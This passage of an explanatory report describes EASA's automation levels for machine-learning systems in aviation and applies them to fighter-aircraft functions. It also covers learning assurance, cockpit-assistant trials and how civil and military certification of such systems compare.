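| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
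| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

The adjectives in the middle column have exact meanings. The user of a "directed" system can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. A "supervised" system makes some decisions fairly independently, but the user still monitors it, shares its picture of the situation and can intervene in every action. The user of a "safeguarded" system oversees operations and can override selected decisions when an alert shows that safety or security requires it. A "non-supervised" system has no user who can override it.

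A system moves from 1A to 1B when it helps the user choose between courses of action. It reaches 2A when it also carries out the action, even if the user made the decision. It reaches 2B when it takes over some authority and can renegotiate who does what during the flight. At 3A, the user can no longer step into every decision, and at 3B no user takes part. More recently, in a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) described a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or having any link to a decision.

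A system's EASA level is fixed, unlike the levels in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, which could change in flight. The system's most advanced capability determines its level, and developers who are unsure must assume the higher one. The 2024 scheme applies only to systems that contain machine learning, so the hand-written associates of the 1990s would have no level.

### Cooperation and collaboration in one descent

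A descent towards an airport shows the difference between 2A and 2B. Under cooperation (2A), the pilot decides to begin the approach, and the assistant sets the flaps and landing gear at agreed points and reports what it has done. The pilot sets the goal, and both follow a division of work that the designers fixed in advance, so the assistant needs to communicate very little.

Under collaboration, the pilot and the assistant share the goal of managing the descent. In EASA's example, the assistant handles speed, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. If a storm then closes the airport, they can divide the work differently. The pilot might take over speed and have the assistant compare other airports. To work this way, the assistant must track the situation, explain what it has detected and interpret the pilot's reply. EASA allows either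 partner to do a given task, but never both at once. The full list of tasks the assistant may perform is fixed at both levels.

### Five fighter functions

EASA's guidance does not cover fighters, but its definitions can be applied to their functions, assuming that each one uses machine learning.

| Function | Level | What would raise the level |
|---|---|---|
| Threat display | 1A | Suggesting how to respond |
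| Route suggestion | 1B | Changing the route itself |
| Automatic countermeasures | 3A | Removing the pilot's power to override |
| Tasking a wingman on the pilot's behalf | 2B | Leaving the pilot to step in only after an alert |
| Target recommendation | 1B | Ordering the attack itself |

A threat display stays at Level 1A even if it predicts where a missile battery's coverage will extend, because EASA counts prediction as support to analysis. If the model only labels radar signals for the fusion software and never interacts with the pilot, Level 0 may fit better.

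A route suggestion is 1B even if the pilot sees only one route, since accepting or amending a single proposal is still a choice. It stays 1B, rather than becoming 2A, when the pilot accepts and an ordinary autopilot flies the route, because EASA's classification excludes tasks done by conventional systems.

Automatic countermeasures are the most debatable case, but 3A fits them better than 2A. Under 2A, the pilot has full authority. EASA puts automatic landing at that level because a pilot who disagrees can break off the approach. A pilot turns automatic countermeasures on and can turn them off to stop the next release, but a flare leaves the aircraft in a fraction of a second and cannot be recalled, so the pilot cannot check every decision before it takes effect. A dispenser that also has manual and semi-automatic modes would still be 3A, because its most advanced mode sets the level.

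An assistant that gives a wingman orders without asking the pilot first has some authority of its own, so it can't be classed as Level 2A. It belongs at Level 2B as long as the pilot can follow and reverse each order. With many wingmen, the pilot could lose that ability even if the software stayed the same. In EASA's example of Level 3A, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. A pilot with eight wingmen might work in much the same way.

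A target recommendation is EASA Level 1B because the pilot decides whether to attack. It remains 1B even if the software shows only one of many contacts, since EASA allows a system at this level to leave out some alternatives. A route suggestion is also 1B, so the level does not measure how dangerous a recommendation is.

### Evidence about data, limits and people

Since engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour to requirements, EASA wants them to justify how it learned, which the agency calls learning assurance. This covers all the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on data it has not seen) and be robust (cope with all foreseeable conditions). Developers must show that their data are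 correct, complete and representative, and keep separate data for testing. The 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

To judge whether data are representative, developers must first define an operational design domain, the range of conditions and combinations of conditions in which the learned part is supposed to work. How well a model identifies radars, for example, might depend on height, distance, direction, weather and the number of other signals. Dividing each of these five conditions into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations. A million recordings would provide an average of ten per combination. But if 90 per cent of the recordings came from the most common tenth of the combinations, the other 90,000 combinations would have only about one each on average.

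The aircraft can also check in flight whether it is still inside the domain. But a model can be wrong well inside its domain, and the check works only for conditions the developers thought to measure.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. The detail and timing of an explanation must suit the person receiving it. Engineers and accident investigators may need recorded inputs and the model's internal values. When the assistant tells a pilot to turn left, the pilot needs to know within a second or two that a missile is approaching from the right.

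The human-factors requirements oblige developers to identify the users, their responsibilities and their expected training, and to involve representative users from planning to approval. Developers must also describe how people will work with the system when it is not performing properly. In its conference paper, EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A target recommender that gives the pilot two seconds to answer could easily fail that test, even though it would be classified as level 1B.

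### The rules in late 2026

None of this guidance is legally binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that comments closed in March 2026. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). As of September, EASA had published neither its replies to the comments nor the second proposal.

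The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (software learning by trial and error). Comments closed on 12 August. These additions matter for fighters because developers often train dogfighting software by reinforcement learning, and automatic countermeasures would need the Level 3 guidance.

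Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show that they comply. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the standard was still a draft on 2 October. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a new target of 31 December 2026 and lists a separate report, due in June 2027, on how far the standard falls short for reinforcement learning.

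### DLR's digital assistants

Recent trials by DLR and its partners show how much of this evidence a cockpit experiment can supply. The simplest assistant, which would be classed as 1B, helps a pilot choose a diversion airport using factors such as distance and runway length. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 11 of 14 pilots said that it helped them decide faster, though faster decisions are not necessarily better. With so few pilots in the study, the share of all pilots who would say the same could be anywhere from about 49 to 95 per cent.

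AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in the JARVIS project, follows the pilot's exchanges with air traffic control during taxi and take-off, supports decisions in cruise and helps prepare for landing. The decision support makes it at least level 1B, and it would be 2A if it also entered settings by itself. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three situations in a simulator, each with and without the assistant. DLR (2025) recorded where they looked, what they decided, their workload and their awareness, and asked how far they trusted the system. DLR's announcement gives no results because the team had not yet evaluated the data.

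This is a good design for studying human factors, but not for establishing reliability. The pilots made 21 × 3 = 63 runs with the assistant. Even if it had made no mistakes, the 3/n rule would show only that it fails in fewer than about 5 per cent of such runs. Learning assurance would also require evidence about the training data and the limits of the domain, which pilot satisfaction cannot provide.

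A second project, DARWIN, comes closer to collaboration. DLR (2025) tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in June and July 2025. The display shows which tasks are waiting and whether the pilot or the software should do them, and it can assign tasks automatically. If the assignments change with the situation and the software can decide and act, the whole system would be 2B. According to CORDIS, the project also tested software that explains the automation's reasoning and validated a detector for obvious pilot incapacitation.

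DARWIN's digital co-pilot has since flown in trials where the team simulated normal and emergency situations, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. DLR's *DARWIN* page states that the trials confirmed lower workload, better situation awareness and safe support for flights with fewer pilots. It gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The safety claim is the hardest to support with a few flights, because EASA requires single-pilot flights to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

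### Who approves a combat aircraft

EU aviation law leaves military aircraft to national governments, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence. Each country therefore approves its own fighters through a military airworthiness authority, such as the Military Aviation Authority in Britain or the Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr in Germany. In France the DGA approves the design, while a separate directorate oversees the safety of state aircraft. Britain, Italy and Japan will each have to approve GCAP or accept one another's findings.

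These authorities already borrow from civil practice. Through the European Defence Agency, governments wrote common military airworthiness requirements modelled on EASA's, which each country can adopt into its own rules. They also share a handbook of certification criteria, adapted from an American military one, that refers to civil requirements where they exist. Civil and military certification can also be combined. EASA certified the basic A400M transport aircraft in 2013, and military authorities dealt with its military functions.

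Defence bodies have also issued broader guidance on AI. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life. The European Defence Agency followed in 2025 with a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. Neither document replaces airworthiness approval. Engineers are also examining what they can use from civil work. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), for example, cites a 2025 conference paper by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart on initiatives suitable for the learning assurance of military AI products.

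Learning assurance and explainability should transfer fairly easily to a fighter, but the operational design domain will be harder to use because an enemy, unlike the weather, has reason to create conditions outside it. For example, air forces keep some radar modes secret until a war, so a model that identifies radars may not receive its most important inputs until combat.

Severity also needs a broader definition. Airworthiness is mainly about danger to the aircraft, its crew and people on the ground. By that standard, a wrong target recommendation that led a pilot to shoot down a friendly aircraft might count as minor, because the pilot's own aircraft could still fly safely. Military authorities would have to count the death of the friendly crew as a consequence of the software's failure, or make sure that a separate weapons review does.

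Frequent updates may cause the most practical trouble. The US Air Force's A-GRA standard keeps mission software separate from flight-safety systems, which works for a route planner that cannot command the controls but not for a learned assistant that can take over the flying. Each retrained version of that assistant may behave differently and would need new safety evidence. An air force that wants new tactics overnight will have to keep learned software away from safety-critical functions or find a much faster way to test it.
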